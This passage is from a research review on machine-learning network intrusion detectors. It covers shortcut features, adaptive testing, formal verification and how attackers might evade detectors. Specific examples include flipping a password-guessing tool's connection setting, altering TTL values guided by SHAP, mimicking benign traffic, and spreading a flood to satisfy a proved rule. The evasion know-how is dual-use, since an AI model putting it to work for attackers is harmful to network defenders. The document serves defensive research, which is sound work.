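Feature-space tests can also miss real dangers. *What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attacker would first try running the attack tool differently, which is much simpler than editing packets. It defines a "host-space perturbation" as any alternative set of operations that achieves the same goal from the machines the attacker already controls. Such a perturbation may change the traffic a great deal, but it is not guaranteed to evade detection.

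Verkerken and colleagues searched the literature for attempts to evade a detector by running different commands on the attacker's machine. A keyword search narrowed 316 papers to 201, which they read, and none had tried it. The closest study delayed traffic by reconfiguring the machine's network connection, which requires administrator rights. Only 12 of the 201 studies collected original traffic from a real network. The review started from six well-known papers and the work linked to them, so it may have missed some studies.

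Their main experiment used Patator, the password-guessing tool from the netUnicorn study. One setting determines whether Patator makes several guesses over one connection or opens a new connection for each guess. An attacker can switch this setting by changing one character of the command, without extra privileges.

They trained five kinds of model on benign traffic and one version of the attack, then tested them on the other version. They used corrected releases of CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, in which the original attack reused connections, and also recorded both versions on a home network with more than 35 active devices. Every model had recall of at least 99% on the version it was trained on, and the table gives its recall on the other.

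| Model | CIC-IDS2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Home network, trained on reused connections | Home network, trained on new connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 49.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 98.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | 0% | 49.0% | 100% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The gradient-boosting model's recall on the changed version fell from 98.6% to below 0.1% when Verkerken and colleagues trained it on all the attacks in CIC-IDS2017 instead of this one alone.

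The home-network results are the most convincing because both versions came from the same machines. For the benchmarks, the researchers had to generate the changed attack in a simulator, so the simulator might have caused some failures. They also simulated the original setting under different network conditions and with a newer operating system. Nine of the ten benchmark models still caught 73% to 99% of that traffic, which suggests the simulator was not the main problem for them. The random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 caught none of it, so its zero in the table may be unrelated to the setting.

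Other changes had mixed effects. Switching to Hydra, a different password-guessing tool, reduced recall to about 2% or less in the three tree-based models, but recall was still 89% to 94% in the support vector machine and the neural network. New settings for Slowloris, the denial-of-service tool, reduced recall to zero in all five models trained on CIC-IDS2017. For port scans, recall was between 57% and 71%. Changing how many guesses Patator ran in parallel made no difference.

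The home network also shows why this attack is hard to imitate by editing rows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* lets its attacker change 42 features, because attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers. At the largest limit the paper treats as realistic, a typical feature can roughly double. Switching Patator's setting changed the number of packets from the server by 155%, because the server answers each guess. Flow duration changed more than fourfold, although Verkerken and colleagues contradict themselves about which version lasted longer. A test that holds the server's replies fixed would miss the change in server packets, even though the attacker can easily cause it.

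Verkerken and colleagues then tried to imitate the change by multiplying or dividing the packet and byte counts by six and adjusting the features that depend on them. They chose six because a reused connection allows up to six guesses. They tested the edited rows on models trained on real examples of the version being imitated. The support vector machine and the neural network caught every row. The three tree-based models caught none, although they had caught practically all the real traffic, so the imitation wrongly suggested that the attack could evade them.

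Adding 80% of the new traffic to the training set raised recall on the remaining 20% to above 99.9%, with no observed loss elsewhere. But this protects only against changes the defender has thought of.

### The case that evasion is impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that researchers have exaggerated the threat. An outsider cannot reach the feature rows, seldom knows which features the detector uses and normally gets no answer from it. Many features are hard to alter, and a defender can deliberately prefer those, using what elShehaby and Matrawy call a perturb-ability score. Changing packets may also break the attack.

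They do find three routes that might work: making random changes, inferring the detector's behaviour from indirect signs such as response times, and practising on a substitute model. But random changes can make an attack easier to detect, indirect signs are unreliable, and the study they cite for substitute models assumes that the attacker has half of the target's training data.

They also tested whether daily retraining would disrupt an attack based on yesterday's model. PGD reduced a neural network's recall from 100% to 50.1% on the day of the attack. The network caught 89.6% of attacks designed for the older model after one round of retraining, and 86.1% after two. A support vector machine's recall fell to zero under attack and returned to 100% with retraining.

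This is good evidence that some attacks go stale, but the attacker in the experiment did not adapt. An attacker who knew about the retraining could look for changes that work against several successive models. The neural network still missed more than a tenth of the stale attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy also altered the entire test set, including benign flows that an attacker would not normally control, so their accuracy figures partly measure how the models handle altered benign traffic.

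Their argument is strong when applied to attacks that need gradients or feature rows, but weaker when applied to a changed tool setting, which needs neither and produces genuine traffic that still carries out the attack. elShehaby and Matrawy concede that, for a similar reason, retraining will probably not affect simple random changes. *The Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks Against ML-powered NIDS in a Realistic Scenario* (2025) also reports that changes to raw captured traffic preserved its function and affected a detector's performance. Verkerken and colleagues would still want that traffic sent from a real machine and recorded again.

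Not knowing which kind of model the detector uses remains an obstacle for an attacker without feedback. In the home network, switching the setting fooled all three tree-based models in both directions, but the support vector machine and the neural network caught everything in one direction.

### Rules for an adaptive test

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the attack has to change too. Testing a repaired detector by replaying attacks designed for the original is therefore not an adaptive test.

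Even well-meant adaptive tests often miss attacks that work. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences and got around every one, although the developers of nearly all of them had run some adaptive tests. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. They recommend attacking the whole defence where possible, looking for the component it depends on most, and trying different search methods. They conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs its own attack.

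Results should use the most effective change for each attack. Suppose each of two changes hides half of all attacks from a detector, and the two halves don't overlap. Averaging the results gives a recall of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between the changes always gets through. The recall of 57% to 71% for port scans has this problem, because it combines several scan settings, some of which hardly affected the detector.

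Carlini and colleagues say the tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. Apruzzese and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic, but a detector that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one with the same options, and the reverse does not hold. Researchers can run both tests, as long as they say which is which. Both tests should place the same limits on traffic, since knowing the model does not let an attacker send impossible packets.

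Applied to shortcut removal, these rules require different disclosures for each mitigation.

| Mitigation | What the attacker should know | A test that would prove little |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion or zeroing | The removed fields, the remaining fields and the retrained model | Altering only the removed fields |
| Randomising during training | The distribution and the finished model | Reusing an attack on the original model |
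| Randomising during use | The distribution, and whether each flow gets a new draw | Judging success from one draw |
| Augmentation | The kinds and ranges of variation | Staying within those ranges |
| Averaging | The weights, the number of draws and how the program chooses them | Altering only the averaged field |

If the defender deletes fields, an attacker who knows which ones were removed can look for proxies for them instead of wasting effort on the fields themselves. Changing a deleted field can still affect the detector indirectly. For example, a smaller TCP window may change packet timing even if the detector never sees the window size.

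Carlini and colleagues allow a developer to keep some randomness secret if the secret is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random values for every flow qualify, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed substitute for each machine's address probably does not, because repeated observations could reveal it. If the developer randomises a field only during training, the finished detector contains no randomness to hide.

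Averaging needs the most care. If the weights depend on the remaining features, changing one of those features also changes the weights, so the attack has to include the weight calculation. If an operator takes overall weights from live traffic, an attacker could also make $S=1$ rare enough to prevent any alarm at a threshold of 0.5. In the two-feature example, adding a quarter more traffic, all harmless flows with $S=0$, would do this by lowering the share with $S=1$ from 50% to 40%. This goes beyond evasion because it alters data that the defence relies on, so the threat model should specify whether the attacker can do it.

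The host-space study comes close to testing a mitigated detector. Before training on the benchmarks, Verkerken and colleagues deleted addresses, flow identifiers, capture times and initial window sizes, and replaced port numbers with three broad categories. Evasion still worked. Their attacker knew which version of the attack the detector had trained on but did not use the list of deletions, so the attack was not adaptive to the mitigation. An attacker who also had that list could do at least as well with the same options. But Verkerken and colleagues did not train the same models with the shortcuts left in, so we cannot tell from their results whether deletion made evasion easier or harder.

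## Can an attacker exploit the bias that remains?

An attacker could probably exploit the bias that remains, but no published study appears to have tested this by removing a detector's shortcuts and then attacking the result with changes chosen in response to the removal. Researchers working on related problems say they left such attackers out. In *BARS*, Ahmad and Ahmed (2026) select small sets of features to reduce false alarms, and they assume an attacker who uses known kinds of attack and does not know which features they selected. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) looks for signs of evasion in packet timing and assumes the attacker does not know that timing is being checked. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who altered other header fields and kept the timing close to normal might evade detection.

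The argument that an attacker can exploit the remaining bias therefore rests on arithmetic, experiments with detectors whose shortcuts had not been removed, and inference from both.

### Features that mislead and features an attacker can set

A feature that fails on a new network may be of no use to an attacker, and one that describes real behaviour may still be easy for an attacker to change.

| | Attacker can set it | Attacker cannot easily set it |
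|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | TTL or initial TCP window size of the attacking machine | Date of capture, format of the capture file |
| Behavioural | Speed of a scan, password guesses per connection | Missing confirmations in a SYN flood, total traffic reaching the victim |

The date of capture is a shortcut that can do damage even though an attacker has little control over it. In Roy and Minu's benchmark, where each type of attack had its own recording period, DNS beaconing came last. A decision tree treats all times after its last split alike. It would therefore handle next year's traffic as if it came from the beaconing recordings, in which only 0.15% of flows were attacks, and it might miss attacks of every kind. An attacker would benefit from that but couldn't increase the benefit, because they can't send traffic at a past date. They have more control over the hour of day, because they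 can choose when to start an attack.

Window size can fail as a detection feature when a company changes operating systems or when an attacker deliberately alters it. The attacker controls it on only one side of the conversation, though, because the victim's machine sets its own window size.

Deleting every known shortcut would empty the top row of the table. The attacker could then use only the behaviour in the bottom left cell and any shortcut the developer missed.

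### A proxy for the deleted feature

Suppose a developer deletes $S$ from the two-feature example but overlooks a third feature, $R$, which equals $S$ in 90% of flows regardless of the label and of $B$. If $S$ records a TTL typical of the laboratory's attack machine, $R$ might record that machine's window size. Then

$$P(R=1\mid Y=1)=0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1=0.86,$$

$$P(R=1\mid Y=0)=0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1=0.14.$$

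The weight of $R$ is $\ln(0.86/0.14)=1.82$, which is larger than $B$'s weight of 1.39, so the retrained detector follows $R$. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 86% in the laboratory and is still 50% on a network where $R$ is unrelated to the label. The developer might mistake the drop in the laboratory for a sign that the shortcut is gone. An attacker can again cut recall to zero by setting $R$ to 0.

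The attacker may not need to know about $R$. If both marks come from the same machine, an attacker who moves to a machine with $S=0$ will also have $R=0$ in 90% of flows, and recall will fall to 10%.

$R$ outweighs $B$ whenever $R$ agrees with $S$ in more than five sixths of flows. Below that level, the detector follows $B$ at the usual threshold, but a stricter threshold can make the detector depend on $R$ again, as happened with partial noise.

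A developer can look for proxies by trying to predict the deleted feature from the ones that remain. The developer has to do this separately for malicious and benign flows. $B$ and $S$ both predict the label, so they agree in 77% of the training flows, and $B$ would look like a proxy if the classes were pooled. Within either class, $R$ predicts $S$ with an AUC of 0.90, while $B$ scores 0.5. The check only works if the deleted feature varies within each class, so it is hard to apply when one machine sent nearly all the attacks.

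Roy and Minu's results may contain a real case of remaining bias. Macro-F1 hardly changed when they deleted addresses and other host identifiers, but the features they kept included the user agent and a client fingerprint, which describe the sending machine's software and could help identify the machine. Alternatively, their models may have relied little on the addresses anyway.

### Bias that the search for shortcuts misses

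Redundant proxies can defeat a search that deletes one feature at a time, as ShortcutCatcher does. Suppose $S$ is gone but two proxies remain, each agreeing with $S$ in 90% of flows independently of the other. The detector learns to follow the proxies when they agree and $B$ when they don't. On a verification network where $S$ is unrelated to the label, the proxies agree 82% of the time, so accuracy is

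$$0.82\times50\%+0.18\times80\%=55.4\%.$$

Deleting either proxy lowers the score from 55.4% to 50%, because the detector then relies on the other. Deleting $B$ also gives 50%, so the search chooses among the three deletions at random. If it deletes a proxy, it will delete the other in the next round and reach 80%. If it deletes $B$, no later set of features beats 55.4%, so it returns the original set, which includes both proxies. An attacker who sets both proxies to 0 evades that detector completely.

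Zhao and colleagues suggest deleting features in groups, which would solve this problem if the group included both proxies. They worry more about features that look harmless individually and act as a shortcut only in combination. That case seems easier for their method because deleting either feature breaks the combination, but the importance ranking must still bring one of them up for deletion.

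The search also keeps shortcuts that work in the verification data. Zhao and colleagues propose using several verification sets, each representing a different possible deployment, which helps if a shortcut fails in at least one of them. The default settings of public attack tools may well work as shortcuts in every set, but an attacker can change those settings.

An attacker might also create a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes backdoor attacks in these terms. The attacker adds training samples that contain a trigger and carry the label the attacker wants, so the model learns to associate the two. The model behaves as expected on inputs without the trigger. Deleting the trigger feature would not improve the score on a clean verification set, which contains no triggers, so the search would probably keep the feature. The attacker needs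 influence over the training data, which is easier to get if the detector keeps learning from live traffic.

Finally, deletion can leave an attack completely undetected. On behavioural features alone, Roy and Minu's LightGBM model caught at least 99.9% of denial-of-service, scanning and SQL injection flows, 93% of password guessing, 89% of malicious messages in MQTT (a protocol for small devices), 36% of ARP spoofing and no DNS beaconing. An attacker who can reach the same goal in several ways will prefer the methods the model catches least often, and would not have to disguise anything.

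If Roy and Minu are right that their models had caught beaconing by recognising the laboratory machine, those detections would have disappeared on any other network. In that case, deletion exposed this weakness before deployment rather than causing it.

### Fewer features to imitate

A detector with fewer inputs may be easier to evade because an attacker has fewer feature values to get right. Ahmad and Ahmed rank each feature by the distance between its average in benign traffic and its average in each attack class, then skip any feature that correlates strongly with one already chosen, keeping as few as five. The method does not try to distinguish shortcuts from behaviour, so TTL could rank highly because of how the laboratory was set up. Skipping correlated features helps remove proxies, but it can also remove redundant evidence of real behaviour that could force an attacker to change several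 features consistently.

Ahmad and Ahmed acknowledge that an attacker could move the selected features towards their benign averages. They argue that this would require access to the model or probing that defenders could notice, and that it would rule out many attacks, particularly floods. A flood has to send a lot of traffic, so that part of the argument is convincing. The argument about access is weaker because the method and the benchmark datasets are public, and an outsider could use them to make a reasonable guess at the features. Ahmad and Ahmed note that imitation threatens every feature-selection method and leave the problem to future work.

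The number of features an attacker can set matters more than the total number of features. After ShortcutCatcher had pruned the features for one collection of Android apps, Zhao and colleagues singled out one that remained, the length of each flow's fourth packet, as meaningful because it reflects how an app is designed. A malware author, unlike an ordinary app developer, has a reason to disguise this length and can often do so by padding the packet.

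Zilouchian, Chavez and Koch (2026), in *Understanding AI Methods for Intrusion Detection and Cryptographic Leakage*, tested imitation of benign traffic on a detector's most important features, such as bytes sent and the rate of connection errors. They clipped each chosen feature in the malicious test samples to the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of benign traffic. They scored the detector by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

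| Features clipped | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|
| None | 0.998 |
| Top 5 | 0.615 |
| Top 10 | 0.579 |
| Top 20 | 0.631 |

Recall fell from about 99% to 34% in the worst case. The last row is odd, because an attacker able to change twenty features could stop at ten. It shows that clipping edits rows by a fixed rule rather than searching for the worst change, so a real search might lower recall further. On the other hand, the researchers edited feature values without producing any traffic, so some of the edited rows may describe traffic that could not exist. Clipping also treats each feature separately, so a row can lie within the benign range on every feature and still be a combination that no benign connection has, which affects whether retraining could catch it.

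### Blind spots and mimicry

*Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways for an attack to succeed. In blind-spot evasion, the altered sample is far from everything in the training data, so the model's output is more or less arbitrary. Retraining on such samples should fix this. In mimicry evasion, the altered sample has the same feature values as benign data. Retraining cannot help because no model can give different labels to identical inputs, so the developer needs additional features.

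They express this as a split of the extra error that an attack causes. Let $f^*$ be the best detector for the original data and $f'$ the best one for the altered data. Let $E$ be the error rate before the attack and $E_a$ the error rate under it. Then

$$E_a(f^*)-E(f^*)=\underbrace{E_a(f')-E(f^*)}_{\text{due to the features}}+\underbrace{E_a(f^*)-E_a(f')}_{\text{due to the learning}}.$$

The formula is useful because many evasions mix the two. Here is how it works for the detector that uses both $B$ and $S$, with equal numbers of malicious and benign flows.

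| | Attacker sets $S$ to 0 | Attacker sets $S$ and $B$ to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Error before the attack | 5% | 5% |
| Error under attack | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Error after ideal retraining | 19.5% | 38% |
| Increase that retraining can fix | 33 points | 14.5 points |
| Increase that needs better features | 14.5 points | 33 points |

The original detector does equally badly in both columns, but it is much harder to repair in the second. There, every attack looks the same as 76% of benign flows. The retrained detector reaches its 38% error only by flagging all of those benign flows, which no operator would accept.

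Even the first column overstates how well retraining works, because it assumes that the attacker won't change tactics again. If the developer retrains only on the altered attacks, $S=1$ occurs only in benign traffic in the training data, and the detector learns to classify any traffic with $S=1$ as benign. It therefore never catches an attacker who goes back to the old machine. If the developer instead trains on equal numbers of old and altered attacks, the detector catches 99% of the old attacks and 80% of the altered ones, with a false-positive rate of 24%.

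Maiorca and colleagues tested retraining on a detector for malicious Flash files, a format once common for web animations. They allowed the attacker only to add content to a file, so that the malware would still run. At a false-positive rate of 5%, 100 additions were enough to evade their support vector machines completely. A random forest still caught about 40% of the altered files, but they had designed the attacks against a support vector machine, so attacks designed against the forest might have evaded it more often. Retraining on 3,000 altered samples helped very little against a new round of attacks.

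They blame the features, because no feature was both much more common in malware than in harmless files and impossible to disguise. As evidence, they estimated how much the attack raised an upper bound on the lowest error any detector could achieve. With 100 additions, the bound rose by 0.076 for the original detector and by 0.131 for the retrained one, so retraining had pushed the attacks closer to harmless files.

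That supports partial mimicry, but it doesn't show that the samples had become indistinguishable, and the estimate assumes that both classes follow bell-shaped distributions. Maiorca and colleagues also remark that retraining hardly affected ordinary performance, which they attribute to the altered malware still differing considerably from benign files. Some of the failures after retraining may therefore have come from new blind spots in the detector.

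For network traffic, the distinction suggests that different kinds of leftover bias need different repairs. A proxy such as $R$ is largely a learning problem, so a developer can delete it or record attacks from more varied machines. The missed DNS beacons are a feature problem, which retraining on single flows cannot fix.

### Attacks guided by feature importance

Tools that help developers find shortcuts can also help attackers choose targets. In *When Explanations Help Attackers*, Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues trained a neural network on InSDN, a dataset recorded on a virtual test network. For each of a flow's first ten packets, the model received the length, time since the previous packet, direction, TCP window size, TTL and TCP flags. The model's F1 score was 99.96%.

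They computed SHAP values for 100 malicious flows. TTL accounted for over 40% of the importance for every type of attack, and window size for 23 to 28%, while packet length and timing had almost no importance. They then took 100 different malicious flows and tried to change the network's decision by altering one value per flow, chosen from the three most important. Altering the fourth packet's TTL changed the decision for 94 flows, and altering either of the other two values worked on none of the remaining six. When they instead altered up to three values chosen at random, 54 of 100 flows evaded detection, but these were the flows used for the SHAP analysis, so the comparison isn't exact.

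TTL seems to distinguish benign from malicious flows only because of how the traffic was recorded. The fourth packet of a benign flow usually had a TTL of 128, a common default, and no malicious flow had that value. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an attacker could exploit a shortcut that nobody has removed, but only indirect evidence about what happens after removal.

An attack that worked by imitating benign traffic should have succeeded with a TTL of 128, but this one needed a much higher value. Mangiacapre and colleagues explain that other features compensated for smaller changes. Such high TTLs were probably rare in the benign training data, so this looks more like a blind spot in the detector than mimicry. Retraining might fix it, and removing the TTL feature certainly would.

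A feature's importance did not reliably predict whether an attacker could exploit it. TCP flags had little importance, yet randomly changing the flags of several packets always reversed the decision. Changing the direction never reversed it, even though direction had an importance of 11 to 27%. Flags control the connection, so many of the random flag changes would break a real attack.

Changes to packet length and timing never worked either, but the network was barely using these two features, so this doesn't show that behavioural features resist attack. If a developer deleted TTL and window size and retrained, the new network would have to rely more on the remaining features, and an attacker might then benefit from changing length and timing.

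Mangiacapre and colleagues made all these changes to the numbers the network received, within their permitted ranges, and did not send any altered traffic. In some protocols the fourth packet comes from the victim, whose TTL the attacker does not set. An outsider would also rarely have SHAP values for the real detector, though the random attempts succeeded more than half the time without them.

Chung and Han (2026), in *A DeepSHAP-based Adversarial Attack on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, also altered only the most influential features, using a dataset from industrial devices. Their attack changed fewer features than conventional attacks did, and an autoencoder scored the altered rows as less unusual. They report that stealthier changes were less effective. Hakim and colleagues measured both feature importance and evasion on industrial traffic, but for evasion they compared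 clean flows with altered ones, not a detector before and after shortcut removal.

### The case for removing shortcuts anyway

Developers should still remove shortcuts that an attacker can control. These are the easiest features to change because the attack doesn't depend on them. A scan works equally well with a different TTL, but takes longer if the attacker slows it down. Changing the TTL cannot fool a detector that never receives it, so removing that feature alone would have blocked the most successful change in the InSDN experiment.

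Most of the benefit comes only when the developer deletes both $S$ and $R$. In the example, against an attacker who only replaces the laboratory machine, recall is zero with $S$ in the model, 10% if the developer deletes $S$ but overlooks $R$, and 80% with both deleted. The false-positive rate on laboratory traffic also rises, from 5% to 14% and then 20%, so a developer who has to keep false alarms low will need better behavioural features to replace what the shortcuts seemed to provide.

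Whether an attacker can exploit the remaining bias also depends on how hard it is to change the behaviour the detector still relies on. In the host-space study, detectors without addresses, capture times or initial window sizes still missed password guessing after a change to one setting of the attack tool. That setting controlled the number of guesses per connection, which was real behaviour but not essential to the attack. The attack does need the guesses themselves, and ten thousand guesses produce ten thousand answers from the server whether or not they share connections. A count of those answers over several hours would therefore be harder to disguise than anything measured within a single flow. An attacker could still stay below a limit on that count by guessing more slowly, but would then need much longer to try the same passwords.

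## Can one defence serve against both a new network and an attacker?

Atif and Ali's comparison of decision trees with a language model suggests that a detector may cope with a new network but be easy to evade, or the reverse. Several proposed defences might help with both problems, but none has good evidence for both.

### Four small detectors on three networks

Hakim and colleagues measured both properties in four small detectors for industrial devices, a decision tree and three neural networks (a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and an LSTM). They trained the detectors on Edge-IIoTset, a laboratory recording, and tested them unchanged on two other datasets, Gotham 2025 and WUSTL-IIoT-2021. To give all three datasets the same inputs, they used only 16 yes-or-no features, covering TCP flags, the protocol and the range each port number falls in.

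They also attacked each detector with HopSkipJump, a method that alters a flow step by step and needs only the detector's decisions. The bottom row of the table is calculated from the share of attacks in each dataset.

| Detector | F1, Edge-IIoTset | F1, Gotham | F1, WUSTL | Accuracy under attack, Edge-IIoTset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 0.134 | about 0.5 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.972 | 0.253 | 0.104 | about 0.06 |
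| Convolutional network | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.102 | about 0.5 |
| LSTM | 0.971 | 0.275 | 0.093 | about 0.06 |
| Flagging every flow | 0.67 | 0.192 | 0.136 | – |

On WUSTL, all four detectors did worse than one that flags every flow. They flagged about 99% of benign flows but only 67% to 98% of attacks. WUSTL does not record TCP flags, so Hakim and colleagues set those features to zero, which may explain part of the failure.

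They conclude that robustness to attack is unrelated to performance on other networks. Their results support only the weaker claim that one does not guarantee the other. On Gotham, the two detectors that resisted the attack best had the lowest scores, but on WUSTL the decision tree resisted well and also scored highest. Four detectors and one attack on 100 flows are too few to establish a relationship or rule one out.

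The attack is also hard to interpret because Hakim and colleagues report no limit on the size of the changes. Without a limit, an attacker can turn any flow into one that the detector labels differently, so the tree may have kept its accuracy only because the search stopped too early. They also describe no step that keeps yes-or-no features at yes or no, so the attack may have produced impossible values, such as a port that is partly in one range.

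The finding about ports is more convincing. Replacing port numbers with ranges was meant to remove a known shortcut, but the detectors then relied on the ranges. Five port-range features accounted for 83% of the tree's SHAP importance and 73% of the perceptron's. The tree's most influential feature was the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

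They claim that balancing the classes changes which network looks harder, but neither of their "balanced" samples was balanced. Their published precision, recall and accuracy imply that attacks made up about 10% of the Gotham sample and 37% of the WUSTL one. This difference probably explains much of the reversal.

Some of the detectors improved after training on local traffic. With 14,805 labelled Gotham samples, the tree's F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638, while the convolutional network did not improve at any sample size. The comparison favours the tree because Hakim and colleagues retrained it on the old and new data together but gave the neural networks only the new data. They did not attack the adapted detectors, so it is unknown whether adaptation made evasion easier.

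### Rules that a verifier can prove

Formal verification can provide stronger evidence than testing because a proof covers every input in a stated region, including traffic that nobody has recorded. Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, used it to make a detector follow rules written by experts. The detector's inputs are the size, timing, direction and TCP flags of a flow's first packets, the protocol, and the time since the previous flow between the same two addresses. They exclude addresses, ports and TTL, so the detector cannot use several well-known shortcuts.

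Their simplest rule describes scans by Nmap, a popular scanning tool. Let $e(x)$ be the time since the previous flow, $s_i(x)$ the size of packet $i$, and $N(x)$ the detector's label. With limits $\beta$, $a_i$ and $b_i$ that the expert chooses, the rule is

$$\forall x:\;\bigl[e(x)\le\beta\bigr]\wedge\bigl[a_i\le s_i(x)\le b_i\text{ for }i=1,2,3\bigr]\;\Rightarrow\;N(x)=\text{malicious}.$$

In words, the detector must flag every flow that closely follows another and has first three packets of about the size Nmap produces. The method works like this:

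1. An expert writes rules for some regions of malicious and benign traffic.
2. A search based on PGD looks inside those regions for flows that the detector labels wrongly.
3. The developer adds these flows to the training data, with the labels that the rules require, and trains the detector on them.
4. A verifier called Marabou translates the network and each rule into linear constraints and looks for any flow that breaks the rule. It either proves that there is none or produces a counterexample.
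5. The expert inspects the counterexample. If it could not be real traffic, for instance because its duration is negative, the expert narrows the rule and tries again. Some rules took more than 40 counterexamples and revisions.

Within a rule's region, the label cannot depend on any feature that the rule leaves free, so the detector cannot use a shortcut there. In the two-feature example, a proof that the detector labels every flow with $B=1$ malicious and every flow with $B=0$ benign would mean that it ignores $S$. But an attacker who sets $B$ to 0 would still evade it, even though the detector obeys both rules. The proof shows only that the detector obeys the rules, so the expert has to make sure that they describe attacks correctly.

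Flood and colleagues trained a small neural network on denial-of-service attacks from CIC-IDS2017. They tested it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and on new attacks they generated with different bandwidths, web pages and padding. The test sets had equal numbers of malicious and benign flows, and the paper labels the scores both F1 and accuracy.

| Test attack | Ordinary training | Training with rules |
|---|---|---|
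| Denial of service, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.558 | 0.911 |
| Denial of service, newly generated | 0.562 | 0.952 |
| SSH password guessing, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.446 | 0.887 |
| FTP password guessing, newly generated | 0.491 | 0.894 |

LUCID, a more complex detector, scored 0.542 and 0.547 on the two denial-of-service tests. The password-guessing results are more surprising because the network's training data included no password guessing. Flood and colleagues explain that both kinds of attack open flows in quick succession, a pattern the network had learned to recognise through the rules.

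As a control, Flood and colleagues trained another neural network on small changes to each recorded flow, of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and verified that such changes could not alter its decisions. It scored only 0.579 on the other dataset, hardly better than with ordinary training. Protecting against small changes therefore did not help with a new dataset, although rules about how attacks behave did.

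The improvement may be smaller on a truly unfamiliar network, because the two public datasets are closely related. The benign traffic in the newly generated tests also came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so the study measured false alarms on only one new source of benign traffic.

### What the proofs leave out

The proved rules covered 83% of the denial-of-service flows in the test data, but the benign rules covered only 2.2% of the benign flows. Flood and colleagues find the low figure encouraging because they wrote rules for only some kinds of benign traffic. But a detector could obey every rule and still raise false alarms on most of the remaining 98%, so an operator would still have to measure its false-positive rate.

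They also used the verifier to attack a separate SQL injection detector that they had trained without rules. The attacker could only delay packets, pad them or switch on extra TCP flags. Delays were by far the most effective, whether the attacker delayed several packets slightly or a few packets for longer. Padding needed much larger changes, and extra flags alone never worked.

This suggests what an attacker might try first, but it doesn't test the detectors trained with rules. Flood and colleagues tested some of those detectors with FGSM and a related method, both of which make small changes without regard to the rules. The best detectors stayed almost perfectly accurate against FGSM but were less accurate against the other method.

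An attacker who knew the rules might have an easier way to evade the detector. One rule requires the detector to accept well-formed web traffic when flows between the same two addresses are infrequent. In a flood from thousands of hijacked machines, each machine could send requests rarely enough to fit that description, and the proof would then guarantee that the detector accepts them. Flood and colleagues did not test this attack.

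The method also needs a lot of expert work and a small model. Verifying all the rules for a model with about 44,000 parameters took eight minutes, but verifying one rule for a model with 2.8 million took about five and a half hours. Detailed rules also add computation, since a rule that allows either direction for each of ten packets requires 1,024 checks. Flood and colleagues reduced this to 16 by covering only the most common patterns, which account for about 60% of the malicious training flows.

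### Choosing features that an attacker cannot alter

A cheaper defence is to keep only features that are hard to manipulate. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, rate each feature on five scales:

- **Function:** 0 for addresses, ports, protocols and connection states, which they assume an attacker cannot change without breaking the attack or the connection, and 1 for everything else.
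- **Range:** from 0.5 for a feature with two possible values to 1 for one with 255 or more.
- **Correlation:** $0.5+0.5/2^c$, where $c$ is the number of other features that correlate strongly with it.
- **Access:** 1 if the attacker can change it directly or through one closely related feature, 0.5 if only through several, and 0 if not at all.
- **Extent:** 0.5 if changing it means altering the whole flow, as with an average, and 1 otherwise.

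The score is the geometric mean of the five ratings,

$$(r_1r_2r_3r_4r_5)^{1/5},$$

so a single 0 makes the whole score 0. As an illustration, the average size of the attacker's packets might correlate with three other features and get full marks on function, range and access. Its score would be $(0.5625\times0.5)^{1/5}=0.78$. elShehaby and Matrawy call a score of 0 low and a score of at least 0.87 high.

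Detectors that used only features with a score of 0 did almost as well as before. A neural network's F1 fell from 0.956 to 0.954 on UNSW-NB15 and stayed at about 0.9998 on a corrected release of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. On a third dataset, padding packets had fooled a support vector machine in up to 39% of attempts, but it never fooled the version restricted to these features. The success rates of two attacks on feature rows also fell to zero, from 20% and 60%.

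These zeros are weak evidence of robustness, because elShehaby and Matrawy reused the same attacks instead of aiming new ones at the remaining features. They assume the attacker does not know which features remain.

A feature that is hard to alter can still be a shortcut. Someone attacking a particular server has to send traffic to its address, so the destination address scores 0. But if every attack in a laboratory recording targets the same server, the address predicts the label only in that recording. elShehaby and Matrawy recognise this danger and replace the address with its country or region. However, researchers also choose the victim's location in a laboratory, so the country or region can be a shortcut too.

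In the two-feature example, suppose an attacker can slow a scan but cannot hide the laboratory machine's mark. Selecting features by their score would then keep $S$ and discard $B$. The detector would catch 95% of attacks in the laboratory whatever the attacker did, but its accuracy would fall to 50% on a network where $S$ is unrelated to the label. elShehaby and Matrawy tested on held-out parts of the same datasets, where a shortcut would still work.

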